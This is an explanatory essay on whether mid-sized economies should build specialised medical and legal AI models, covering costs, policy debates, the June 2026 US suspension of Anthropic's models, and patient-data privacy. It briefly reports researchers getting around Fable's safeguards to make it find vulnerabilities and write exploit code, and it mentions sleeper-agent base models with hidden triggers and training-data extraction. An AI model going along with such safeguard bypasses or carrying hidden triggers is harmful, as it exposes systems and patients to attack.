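# Specialised AI models for medicine and law as an alternative to frontier AI for mid-sized economies

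## What specialised models are and why mid-sized economies consider them

A specialised AI model is one trained or adjusted for a single professional field, such as medicine or law. Governments outside the United States and China have taken an interest in such models because the most capable general systems now cost more than they can easily afford. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The necessary computers are also concentrated in a few places. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) reported that the United States controlled about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. A model for doctors or lawyers looks affordable by comparison, but it is less clear what a country would be paying for,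 because people use "domain-specific AI" to mean at least four different things.

### How a language model is made

Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, programs that take in and produce text. Each one contains a neural network, a long series of calculations in which numbers called weights set how strongly each element affects the next. Developers find these weights through training rather than writing them by hand.

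In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous body of text and have it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). A training algorithm compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Over billions or trillions of examples, the weights come to encode grammar, facts and common patterns of argument. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

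A freshly pretrained network is good at continuing a text but bad at following instructions, so developers next put it through post-training, either by giving it good answers to imitate or by rewarding the answers they prefer. This stage needs much less computing power than pretraining but a lot of human labour. For a medical model, doctors have to do some of that work, which is one reason a country with many doctors and few chips might see an opportunity. The base model is the existing model that developers turn into a specialised one.

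The finished weights are a file. The developer of a closed model keeps that file, and customers send their questions over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file, run it on their own machines and train it further. (Open-source is a stronger term, which usually implies that the developer has also released the code and training data.) A developer can stop serving a closed model, but cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded.

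A general-purpose model is trained for use across all subjects. "Frontier" describes how capable a model is compared with the best of its time. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on AI safety, uses computing effort as the measure and counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. A general-purpose model can fall well below that threshold. France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere, South Korea's LG and public universities in Switzerland have all produced general-purpose models that are not usually ranked among the world's most capable.

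### Four kinds of domain-specific AI

Vendors could use the term "domain-specific AI" for quite different systems, whether they are offering them to a hospital doctor choosing an antibiotic for a pneumonia patient with weak kidneys or to a housing adviser checking whether a landlord's eviction notice is valid.

One option is to train a new model from scratch, mostly or entirely on text from the field, such as medical papers and patient notes, or statutes, judgments and tenancy agreements. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Promises and challenges of applying large language models in the healthcare domain*, list two medical examples. BioGPT (2022) was trained on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. GatorTronGPT (2023) had training data that included 82 billion tokens of clinical text. Both are small. BioGPT has 1.5 billion weights and the larger GatorTronGPT 20 billion, compared with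 more than 500 billion for the general-purpose models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2024 and 2025. The supply of professional text is limited, and a model trained mainly on it learns the field's vocabulary but is exposed to less of everything else, including the ordinary language in which a tenant describes a problem.

More often, developers take a general model and post-train it for the field. Google's Med-PaLM 2, from 2023, is the best-known medical example. A doctor's model might learn from thousands of worked cases in which specialists adjusted doses for poor kidney function, and a housing adviser's model might learn from eviction notices marked with housing lawyers' verdicts. The base model supplies the general language ability, and the new training adds the profession's methods. The model stores what it learns this way in its weights, so when the antibiotic guideline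 or the housing statute changes, it keeps answering from the old one until somebody retrains it or supplies the new text.

Retrieval gives a model relevant text to answer from and can leave its weights unchanged. When a doctor asks a question, software searches current guidelines and the hospital's drug list, then passes the question and the relevant passages to a general-purpose model. For an adviser's legal question, it searches statutes and recent judgments. The model answers from those passages and can cite them. If the law changes, someone replaces a document. The result is a specialised tool, meaning a product for one field, but it need not contain a specialised model, and users would have trouble telling from the screen whether it does.

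Single-task models are another kind of specialised model, and they are much older than chatbots. An X-ray classifier, for example, estimates the probability that a chest image shows pneumonia, but it cannot discuss treatment. A legal model might sort scanned notices by type or flag undated ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such systems narrow AI. They can be cheap to train, and they are comparatively easy to check because experts can agree beforehand on the right answer for each image or notice.

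Real products combine these types. Wang and colleagues describe designs in which a language model coordinates the work, calls single-task models for precise calculations and retrieves documents. The distinctions still matter when a government reads the evidence. Good trial results for an X-ray classifier don't justify building a national medical language model. Similarly, if a legal research tool works well because of its document collection, that doesn't show that anyone needed to change the model's weights.

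### Which countries count as mid-sized economies

In this debate, a mid-sized economy is a country with substantial wealth and institutions but no developer of frontier models. Many authors use the term "middle power" instead, and they disagree about which countries qualify.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit test. It defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models and what they have to demonstrate. A jurisdiction meets the first condition if, according to published outside estimates, no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the Californian threshold, by 30 July 2026. The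 sample consists of the European Union, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Switzerland, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil, Peru, Chile, Canada and Australia. The researchers chose it partly for regional spread and for the languages they could read, so a country that isn't listed may still qualify. The Netherlands and Sweden, for example, would pass the same test.

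France and Canada are borderline cases. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, and the two countries stay on the list only because outsiders estimate that neither company has built a frontier model. The United Kingdom is on the list even though the AI laboratory DeepMind began there, because Google bought it in 2014. South Korea could drop off the list if its plans for a frontier model succeed.

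In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht used "AI middle powers" for the most advanced economies other than the United States and China, naming Germany, France, India, Japan and South Korea. In *The Race Worth Winning* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), Leicht and Ball define them as countries with significant institutional and industrial capacity that cannot develop frontier AI. Schwab and colleagues deliberately dropped wealth as a condition because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers in their sample. That makes sense for a study of regulation. But building a medical model takes money, computers and hospitals with usable records, so wealth has to be a condition here, which leaves the poorer countries in the sample at the edge of the category. "Mid-sized" loosely describes a country's position in AI, since Germany, Japan and India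 are among the largest economies in the world.

### The options open to such a country

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best AI systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. The larger this gap, the more a country loses by doing without the best models. Its choice among the following options matters a great deal if the gap is large, but nearly any of them will do if it is small.

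A country can try to build a frontier model alone. South Korea intends to put 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) into such a project starting in 2027 (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Of that, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest is for training data. The stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which is a more modest goal than matching the best American ones. In projections reproduced by Abecassis and colleagues, the cost of a single leading training run rises from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the computing cluster behind it rises from $3 billion to about $21 billion.

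Those authors recommend that several countries build AI jointly, with CERN and Airbus as precedents. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so partners can split that cost and each pay for their own use.

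Buying access is the simplest course. A hospital or ministry pays an American or Chinese company to use a closed model that is close to the best available, but it can use the model only as long as the seller and the seller's government allow it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Some countries try to bargain for firmer terms. The United Arab Emirates, for example, offered capital, energy and a site for data centres in exchange for privileged access, according to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026).

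A country can also download open-weight models and adapt them to its own language and rules. It then keeps control of its copy at low cost, but the copy is probably somewhat less capable than the best closed models.

The last option is to build models for chosen fields and leave general-purpose models to others. *Sovereign AI* (2025), a paper with case studies of India and the Gulf, advises India to pursue domain-specific models that match public priorities rather than a frontier language model. Chatham House also recommends that middle powers specialise, but in a broader sense. Its main examples are the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. Its list also includes AI applications for particular domains, though a legal model gives its owner far less leverage over other countries than ASML has.

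These options overlap. A national medical model will usually start from existing open weights, so building for chosen fields is often a form of adapting open models. A specialised tool that sends queries to a closed American model is a form of buying access. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, propose combining negotiated guarantees of access, open models as a hedge and capability pooled with neighbours. Leicht and Ball think the contest worth entering is over who best adapts frontier AI to their government and economy, which doesn't require a country to build models.

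### Why medicine and law

Doctors and lawyers are expensive and take many years to train, so saving even part of their time is worth a lot. Models can save time without diagnosing patients or arguing cases in court. Wang and colleagues conclude that text-based models are currently most useful to medicine for pulling information together and reducing paperwork. High salaries also raise the cost of building a model, because the examples and corrections that experts write are among the most expensive training data. A state that runs its own health service already employs many of the people who could produce this data.

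Medicine and law both follow national rules, law far more than medicine. Pneumonia is the same disease in France and Japan, though the recommended antibiotic may differ with local resistance and the drugs licensed there. An eviction notice that is valid in one country may have no legal effect in another. General-purpose models also tend to do worse in languages that are scarce in their training data, and few foreign developers have a strong commercial reason to master a small country's tenancy law.

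The records that would help are also held locally. Hospitals and public insurers hold patient files, court registries hold many judgments, and privacy law or professional secrecy often prevents these records from leaving. An open-weight model can run inside the hospital, so a doctor can ask about a patient without sending the question elsewhere.

Accountability for mistakes is another consideration. A doctor owes a duty of care to the patient and an adviser owes one to the tenant, and a regulator or court in their own country can hold them to it. Brookings advises middle powers to concentrate on sectors where the operator's identity and legal jurisdiction are requirements, so that a cheaper foreign product doesn't automatically win. Its list includes hospitals and health systems, along with power grids, railways and ports, but not courts or law firms, so extending the advice to law requires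 a separate argument. Specialised models already face strong competition in both fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that leading general-purpose systems were passing professional licensing exams in medicine and law by early 2026.

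## The arguments for and against specialising

The argument for specialising has four premises, and any of them could fail without the others.

1. A mid-sized economy cannot afford to build a frontier model. This is an empirical claim about costs.
2. Most of the value of AI comes from putting it to use, and models somewhat behind the frontier are good enough for that. This is empirical too, but the answer may differ between a hospital ward and a courtroom.
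3. A country's own records, laws and language give it a lasting advantage. Researchers can measure the advantage today. Whether it lasts is a forecast.
4. A country with its own specialised models depends less on foreign suppliers. Anyone can check where a model's weights come from, so this is partly empirical, but how much independence is worth paying for is a political judgement.

The first two premises support buying foreign AI and using it well as much as they support building anything, so the case for specialised models depends mostly on the last two.

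### Can a mid-sized economy afford the frontier?

A rich country could afford the $6.6 billion projected for a leading training run in 2028, but the training run is a small part of the cost of catching up. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that a coalition of democracies starting a frontier laboratory almost from scratch would need to spend about $500 billion over four years.

| What the money would buy | Leicht's estimate |
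|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, installed in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and compensation to keep voters and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for the shares they give up at American companies | $65 billion |
| Existing AI companies and their teams | $25 billion |
| Stopgap computing power until the new data centres open | $25 billion |
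| Electricity, power stations and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht disclaims expertise in chips and data centres and vouches only for the estimate's order of magnitude. The breakdown still shows why reports of Chinese companies training strong models for a few million dollars are a poor guide to the full cost. Those figures cover only the final training run, but a laboratory also pays for earlier experiments, post-training, and running its own coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision. South Korea plans to buy 10,000 chips, about a three-hundredth of the number in Leicht's estimate, though they are of a newer generation.

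The premise looks sound for a single country but weaker for a group. Leicht's most likely founding members are the European Union, Canada and Australia, and $125 billion a year is roughly half a per cent of their combined economic output. Germany has taken on debt of a similar size before. The harder problems are political. The United States could refuse to sell the chips, or offer one member a better deal for leaving. Leicht predicts that the joint project will not happen.

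*Against Comparative Advantage*, a blog post by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, argues that countries can create an advantage by investing in it, as well as inherit one. It uses South Korea's steel industry as a reason to distrust experts who tell a country what it cannot do. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that South Korea should make machinery instead of steel. The country had no iron ore reserves, and the world's most efficient steelmaker was next door in Japan. The US Export-Import Bank then declined a loan to the planned steelworks, POSCO. By 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer.

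The comparison with steel is limited. A good steel plant stays competitive for many years, which gives a newcomer time to catch up, but Leicht points out in *Import Imperatives* that the AI clusters American companies are bringing online in a single year are far larger than the ones that gave them their present lead. *Against Comparative Advantage* doesn't recommend racing these companies either, and instead proposes a national model that stays behind the frontier and serves as a fallback.

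### Are near-frontier models good enough?

Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) makes the optimistic case for countries like the UK and Canada. It argues that some military systems may need to be milliseconds faster than an adversary's, but for the great majority of uses, including healthcare, a model close to the frontier is good enough, and how widely people use it matters more.

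Leicht doubts this, arguing that small differences in capability decide the outcome wherever competition is fierce. Trading firms already spend heavily to gain microseconds. Leicht expects the same pressure to spread to whole industries and to governments, which could face a flood of regulatory filings and lawsuits that their opponents wrote with better AI. Attackers will also use AI against a country's computer networks.

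*Against Comparative Advantage* narrows the disagreement by distinguishing domains where a country needs to keep up with its rivals, such as national security and winner-take-most markets, from those where it simply needs a capable model. Most medicine belongs in the second group. A French hospital treating pneumonia isn't competing with one in Texas, so its patients aren't harmed when the Texan doctors have a better model, though they might be better off if their own doctors had it too. A later section discusses measuring any such benefit.

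In litigation, however, a housing adviser with a national legal model may face a landlord's lawyer who pays for the best American one, and a small difference between the two models could matter a good deal. Routine legal work, such as checking whether a notice is dated, is closer to the hospital case. Even in a hospital, a slightly weaker model may be fine for writing discharge letters but inadequate for defending the network against an attacker with a stronger one. In *Cut Off*, Leicht writes that plans relying on "merely good-enough models" assume that defenders get important capabilities before attackers do, and recent restrictions on access make that assumption less safe.

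Leicht does concede a role for models behind the frontier. *The Moonshot* lists among their merits secure access in domains where the frontier doesn't matter, and unlimited specialised post-training on data that the owner doesn't want to share. A medical model trained on a public insurer's records would fit this description.

The worry is that once governments have paid for such a model, they may steer public purchasing towards it or put burdensome rules on foreign competitors. Leicht cites French civil servants who struggle with an official video-call program before giving up and using the telephone. A health ministry with a national medical model would face the same temptation, and patients would suffer if the model was worse. The funding also gives ministers a reason to put off other decisions, because they can always point to the national project as a sign that the problem is being dealt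 with. None of this is inevitable, since a ministry could pay for a model and leave hospitals free to ignore it, though that would take some discipline.

### Does local knowledge give a lasting advantage?

People on both sides of this debate accept that mid-sized economies have valuable expertise and records. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, says Europe's wealth lies in its knowledge and data in fields such as machinery and biotechnology. Germany is already betting on these strengths. *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (DW, 2026) reports that Deutsche Telekom opened an Industrial AI Cloud in Munich in February 2026, a data centre meant to reduce reliance on American computing providers.

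Factories are a better example than law firms, however. In the *Roadmap*, Leicht advises countries to look for bottlenecks, things that stay scarce when intelligence becomes cheap, such as robots, industrial capacity and privileged data. Leicht also warns against over-relying on knowledge services that AI could replace or that could move cheaply to the United States or China. Much legal drafting and research looks like that kind of service. Medicine is a mixed case, because someone still has to examine patients and perform operations.

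In most countries, only licensed lawyers may do certain legal work and only licensed doctors may prescribe. These rules protect local professionals but not local AI models, because a lawyer licensed in Denmark can still use an American chatbot.

Medical data offers a more defensible advantage than legal data, even though medicine varies less from country to country than law does. Statutes and many judgments are public, so a foreign developer can train on them or fetch them when a user asks a question. The main obstacle is the developer's lack of interest in a small market, which could change quickly if adding a country becomes cheap. Patient records are much harder to obtain.

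The economist Caffarra is more concerned with who controls the data than with how long it stays scarce. Caffarra criticises the proposal that American companies supply the models and Europe supplies the factories. To be useful inside a company, a model would need to take in the company's processes, trade secrets, contracts and prices. Once the company has organised itself around one supplier's system, it cannot switch to another, and Caffarra expects the supplier to take most of the profit, whatever the contract promised. This happened to European businesses that built on American search engines and app stores. It could also happen to a health service that built its records system around one foreign model.

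In a second essay, *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) attacks Leicht's later article *Alliance Engine* for advocating this bargain. By Caffarra's account, Leicht answers that American companies would keep their promises because they also need data centre sites and a share in industrial growth from Europe. Caffarra also quotes the article's statement that "small, specialised approaches seem ineffective on cost and on quality", and objects that this claim relies on announcements by the frontier companies themselves. That objection to the evidence is reasonable, but it doesn't show that specialised models are effective. Caffarra argues for European control of the computers and models, which a large general-purpose open-weight model running in a European data centre would provide just as well as a small medical one.

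### Does specialising reduce dependence?

In June 2026 the United States showed what dependence can mean in practice. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Less than two weeks before the order that followed, Anthropic had announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries would get access to Mythos.

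The order, which arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). To comply, Anthropic turned off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, as it told customers that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). These included Claude Opus 4.8, which now receives the requests that Fable's safety filter blocks.

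The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic is a party to the dispute, but if its account is right, foreign customers lost access because of a capability that was also available in a Chinese model they could download.

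American users got Mythos, the stronger model, back first. On 26 June the government approved it for a group of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on 30 June that exporting either model no longer required a licence. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but the day before, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos access for international partners. Anthropic also promised US agencies expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The government also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a time, then relented.

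A hospital outside the United States that had built a tool on Fable would have lost it for more than two weeks. If its software allowed a change of model, it could have switched to Opus 4.8 the same evening and had a somewhat weaker tool. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines would have been unaffected. The episode therefore supports the premise, but it also supports the much cheaper precaution of keeping a second model ready. That precaution might not be enough under a longer or wider ban, and the June order's legal form did not limit it to two models or 18 days.

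*Import Imperatives* separates three risks of dependence that people often treat as one. A supplier may raise its prices, which customers can guard against by using software that lets them change suppliers. It may ration access because computing power is short, which is less of a problem for customers with several providers in several places. Its government may also cut customers off. For that risk, Leicht suggests secure national data centres for the most sensitive work and a developer such as France's Mistral as a shared fallback for allies. A specialised model running on local machines protects against all three risks, but only for the tasks it can do.

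A specialised model also has to run locally. Some companies let customers adjust a closed model that stays on the company's servers. A medical model made that way would stop working, along with the company's other models, if the country lost access to those servers.

#### Whose base model?

Even a model that a hospital runs on its own computers is usually built on one from elsewhere. Developers of specialised models tend to start from the best-known open-weight models, which are American or Chinese. *Against Comparative Advantage* mentions HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed company whose Arabic models are based on Meta's Llama 2.

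A country that already has a model's weights still depends on the developer to release the next version. Developers have commercial reasons to stop doing so, because frontier models cost billions and it is hard to earn that back from something people can download for free. According to the post, the Chinese company Alibaba kept the latest two models in its popular Qwen series closed, and Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark partly because the model had triggered internal safety thresholds. If this became the norm, a national medical model would keep working, but its base model would become outdated and it would fall further behind the best systems.

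Another concern with Chinese base models is that a developer could train one as a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until a trigger changes its behaviour. Researchers have made progress in detecting these hidden behaviours but have no reliable method, and further training on medical cases would not necessarily remove them. *Against Comparative Advantage* concludes that countries can't rely on Chinese models where frontier capability matters most. The risk exists in principle with American weights too, though the post doesn't dwell on it.

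Caffarra is less alarmed, because open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones, have greatly narrowed the gap with Silicon Valley, and businesses in Europe and the United States are adopting them. Many such models are available for now. A country could also build on a weaker model from another mid-sized economy, such as one from Mistral or the Swiss universities, but it would still need chips, most likely from Nvidia.

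### The rival strategies

Leicht mainly recommends that countries import AI. A government would negotiate framework agreements with American developers that guarantee capabilities for the state and set the terms on which private firms can buy. Leicht thinks ordinary subscriptions are inadequate because young companies keep changing their prices and products. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggested offering a gigawatt of data-centre capacity within one to two years in exchange for access on equal terms. Forethought, a research organisation, adds that countries could buy shares in frontier companies and adopt AI so widely that cutting them off would hurt the seller.

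Importing frontier AI immediately gives doctors and lawyers better models than specialising is likely to. Chatham House lists speed and stability among the benefits of aligning with a superpower, and little room for manoeuvre among the drawbacks. Access agreements have a particular weakness, which became clear in June when the US government forbade Anthropic to serve its foreign customers, although the company wanted to. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped, and neither would a domestic data centre, because the order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. Leverage over Washington might help.

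Niches in the supply chain are attractive because a country that makes something the American AI industry can't do without has a reason to expect fair treatment. *The Future's Not Set*, a post by the blogger guywj, describes Judith Dada's proposal to pool such assets, including ASML's Dutch chip-printing machines, South Korean memory chips, Japanese chip-making equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, also favours partnerships around complementary strengths over full independence. Brookings thinks middle powers can preserve some choice by acting together, though none can match the two leaders alone.

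But threats invite retaliation, and *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that a chokepoint gives leverage only to a country that can endure the US response in AI, trade or defence, and that few can. Washington could also win over the members of a coalition one at a time. The advice is of limited use anyway to countries without a company like ASML. Few health ministries have a say in chip policy, so a country could pursue both a supply-chain niche and a medical model without much conflict.

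*Against Comparative Advantage* comes closest to supporting specialisation. It recommends that countries keep buying American frontier AI as their first choice, while state-backed laboratories build general-purpose open models as a fallback. Domestic companies would then use their private data to train specialised systems on top of these national models. This would end the reliance on foreign base models, and a better fallback would strengthen a country's position when negotiating access to frontier AI. It would also cost far more than adapting another developer's model, and the post does not settle whether the laboratories could find the computing power and talent to keep up with the best open models.

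*The Moonshot* contains an argument against all second-best models, including specialised ones. If the United States restricts access to frontier AI, and the frontier is as important as Leicht fears, a model some way behind is no substitute. If it doesn't, a country would do better to import. The only worthwhile sovereign project would therefore be the $500 billion one. Leicht offers the essay both as a plan for that project and, for sceptics, as a demonstration that the plan is absurd. He still describes access deals and leverage as the best option in the opening.

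This argument is hard to answer when it concerns national power, but much less convincing when it concerns hospitals. In June 2026 the best models were briefly unavailable while good ones remained, which fitted neither case. A doctor who has lost the best model is still better off with a decent one than with none, and hospitals normally keep imperfect backups, such as diesel generators.

Developing frontier AI jointly, with costs shared as the OECD post describes, would avoid the dilemma if it succeeded. Leicht accepts the logic of pooling but thinks governments would dilute the project until it produced one more company behind the frontier. To stop members from leaving, governments would have to commit most of the money, staff and computing power irrevocably in advance. Leicht values Airbus, a precedent that Abecassis and colleagues also use, mainly as a model of public ownership, in which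 governments take the early risk and hold the shares.

### How specialising fares in four possible futures

The best strategy depends on how AI develops. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy describe four scenarios, which differ in how fast the frontier is advancing and how large the frontier premium is. They name these Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. They add that the two variables influence each other, since heavy spending on computing may produce both rapid progress and a widening lead, and that the world may move from one scenario to another. They don't assess medical or legal models, but we can work out roughly how such models would do in each scenario.

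In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and there is a large gap between the leading systems, held by one company or a small group, and everyone else's. The leading companies can prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, and the US government tightly restricts who may use the best models. Open base models fall further behind each year, and so do the specialised models built on them. A national medical model would be valuable as insurance against losing access to better systems, though its medical performance would probably be disappointing. It might matter more than a legal model, because medical AI overlaps with the biology that governments worry about, while legal drafting is a less likely target for controls. *Against Comparative Advantage* notes that OpenAI has already released its life-sciences system, GPT-Rosalind, only to approved users. The Carnegie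 paper suggests that the best option for some countries in this world is a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

If progress is slow but the gap stays large, a specialised model lasts longer, so developers have years to collect data, test the model and recover their costs before something much better appears. Whether it is worth building depends on how much of the gap extra training in one field can close. If it can close most of the gap, specialising helps a country more in this scenario than in any other, because the alternative is to queue for access to foreign systems. If it can close very little, the country will have spent years improving a product that is still inferior.

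When progress is fast and the gap is small, good open models are plentiful, so dependence is a minor problem, but each model is soon out of date. A team that spends a year turning a base model into a legal adviser may find that the newest free model gives better answers without any special training. The specialised weights would then be a poor investment. The housing lawyers' verdicts and the test cases would keep their value, because the team could reuse them on the next base model or to choose which model to buy.

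If AI progress is slow and the gap between frontier and other models is small, specialising is cheap and a country can expect several years of use from a good open model adapted to its own drug lists and tenancy law. Buying from abroad is also least risky in this scenario, because no supplier has much that others lack. The countries that gain most are then those that get hospitals and courts to use the tools. A country with an excellent national model that doctors are reluctant to use would do worse than one with an ordinary imported model that doctors use every day.

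## The health and legal data these models need

Local data is the main reason to expect that a mid-sized economy could build something foreign companies can't. A national health service holds billions of records, and a court system may hold millions of judgments. But much of this material is hard to obtain in bulk, and it often isn't what developers lack most. Developers use data for four purposes.

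| Purpose | Medical example | Legal example | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the field's language and facts | Journal papers, textbooks, patient notes | Statutes, judgments, commentary | Plentiful in English, thinner in smaller languages |
| Learning how experts work | Dose adjustments with a specialist's reasons | Eviction notices with a housing lawyer's verdict on each | Scarce |
| Marking answers | A doctor's checklist for a good answer | A lawyer's checklist for a good answer | Scarce |
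| Testing the finished model | Patients the model has never seen | Disputes the model has never seen | Scarce, and useless once leaked |

Developers call a marking checklist a rubric. For the pneumonia patient with weak kidneys, a rubric might give points for lowering the dose and deduct points for suggesting a drug the patient is allergic to.

Doctors, judges and publishers produce plenty of text in their ordinary work, but few experts write rubrics unless someone pays them. Patient records often lack the reasoning that would make them useful as worked examples. A record might show that the doctor chose a lower dose without explaining why, and the choice may have been wrong. A specialist then has to review the case, which takes time they could spend seeing patients.

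Test cases are scarce for a different reason. A model may repeat the answer to a case it was trained on, so developers have to set test cases aside before training and keep them private. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), a study of intensive-care patients in three American hospital systems, used 70% of the records for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for the final test. For two of the systems, the researchers trained on earlier admissions and tested on the latest ones, which is close to how a hospital would use the model. They couldn't do this with the third dataset because its owners had shifted each patient's dates at random to protect privacy.

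### From a hospital ward to a training set

Suppose an English hospital admits the pneumonia patient. The doctors type notes, and clinical coders later translate the diagnoses into codes from ICD-10, an international list in which pneumonia of unspecified cause is J18.9. Codes are easy to count and compare, but they leave out most of what the doctors wrote. *TEDDY* (2026), which presents a model that predicts children's future diagnoses, used about 73 million diagnoses from 1.6 million patients of Texas Children's Hospital. It dropped the detail after each decimal point, so J18.9 would become J18, which left 1,841 codes for all these diagnoses.

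Next, someone has to link the records. The hospital has a record of the admission, but the patient's GP (family doctor) may have years of kidney tests, and only the death register shows whether the patient died at home six months later. In England, the NHS number links these records. GP records are the difficult part, because each practice legally controls its own patients' records and is responsible for how it shares them (Ali, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, 2026), and England has about 6,000 practices.

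Staff then remove identifiers by deleting names and addresses, replacing the NHS number with a meaningless one and often blurring the dates. The final *TEDDY* dataset contained only substitute patient numbers, diagnosis codes and counts of days. Doctors' notes are much harder to clean, since a remark about the patient's job or famous brother can identify the patient. But a developer who wants a chatbot needs that kind of text, because a model trained only on codes can predict the next diagnosis but can't hold a conversation about it.

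Researchers usually analyse the cleaned data in a secure research environment, a set of computers from which they can't remove the records. They must first explain their purpose and obtain approval, and staff check any results before releasing them. Melanie Ivarsson, chief executive of the UK's new Health Data Research Service, called this "a very manual process" in evidence printed in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026). Approval is also slow. Ivarsson had heard of researchers who took maternity leave and came back to find that their data still wasn't available.

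This system suits studies that end in a table of averages. A trained model is much harder to check because it may contain patient data within millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read. If the checkers won't release the model, hospitals can use it only through an environment that the health service set up for research.

### Why removing names isn't enough

A medical history can be distinctive enough to identify a patient. An employer who knows a patient's age, the week they had pneumonia and the year of an earlier operation might find only one matching record, and could then read the rest of it. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code were enough to identify 87% of Americans.

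A recent British example is UK Biobank, which holds data on half a million volunteers. Hospital records that the NHS had supplied to Biobank appeared online several times, according to medConfidential's *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you*. The Guardian re-identified individuals and their full hospital histories using other information in the dataset. medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of NHS records, is a harsh critic of Biobank. Biobank maintains that these records are not personal data.

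European and British data protection law does not cover anonymous data. It generally still treats records as personal data if they are pseudonymised, meaning that a code has replaced the name but someone could still work out who the person is. Health services often describe data as "de-identified", which can mean either.

Training also creates a problem called memorisation. Training makes the sequences in the data more probable. If thousands of patients had a cough, then an X-ray, then an antibiotic, the model learns a general pattern. But if only one patient had a certain combination of rare diseases, the model may in effect store that patient's history, and someone who typed in the first half might get the second half back. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021) demonstrated this with ordinary text. It reported recovering hundreds of passages word for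 word from OpenAI's GPT-2, including names and telephone numbers, some of which appeared in only one document.

Developers can delete duplicate records, attack their own model before release, or add random noise during training to limit each patient's influence on the weights. The noise reduces accuracy, probably most for rare diseases. Developers can also train on artificial patient records, but the program that generates them has learned from real records and may copy them. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, a 2026 paper, raises this concern about programs that generate electronic health records (EHRs).

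The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Regulators have to judge case by case how likely someone is to extract personal data from it. A developer may therefore work on a medical model for years without knowing whether regulators will treat the finished weights as anonymous or as personal data.

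### Foresight

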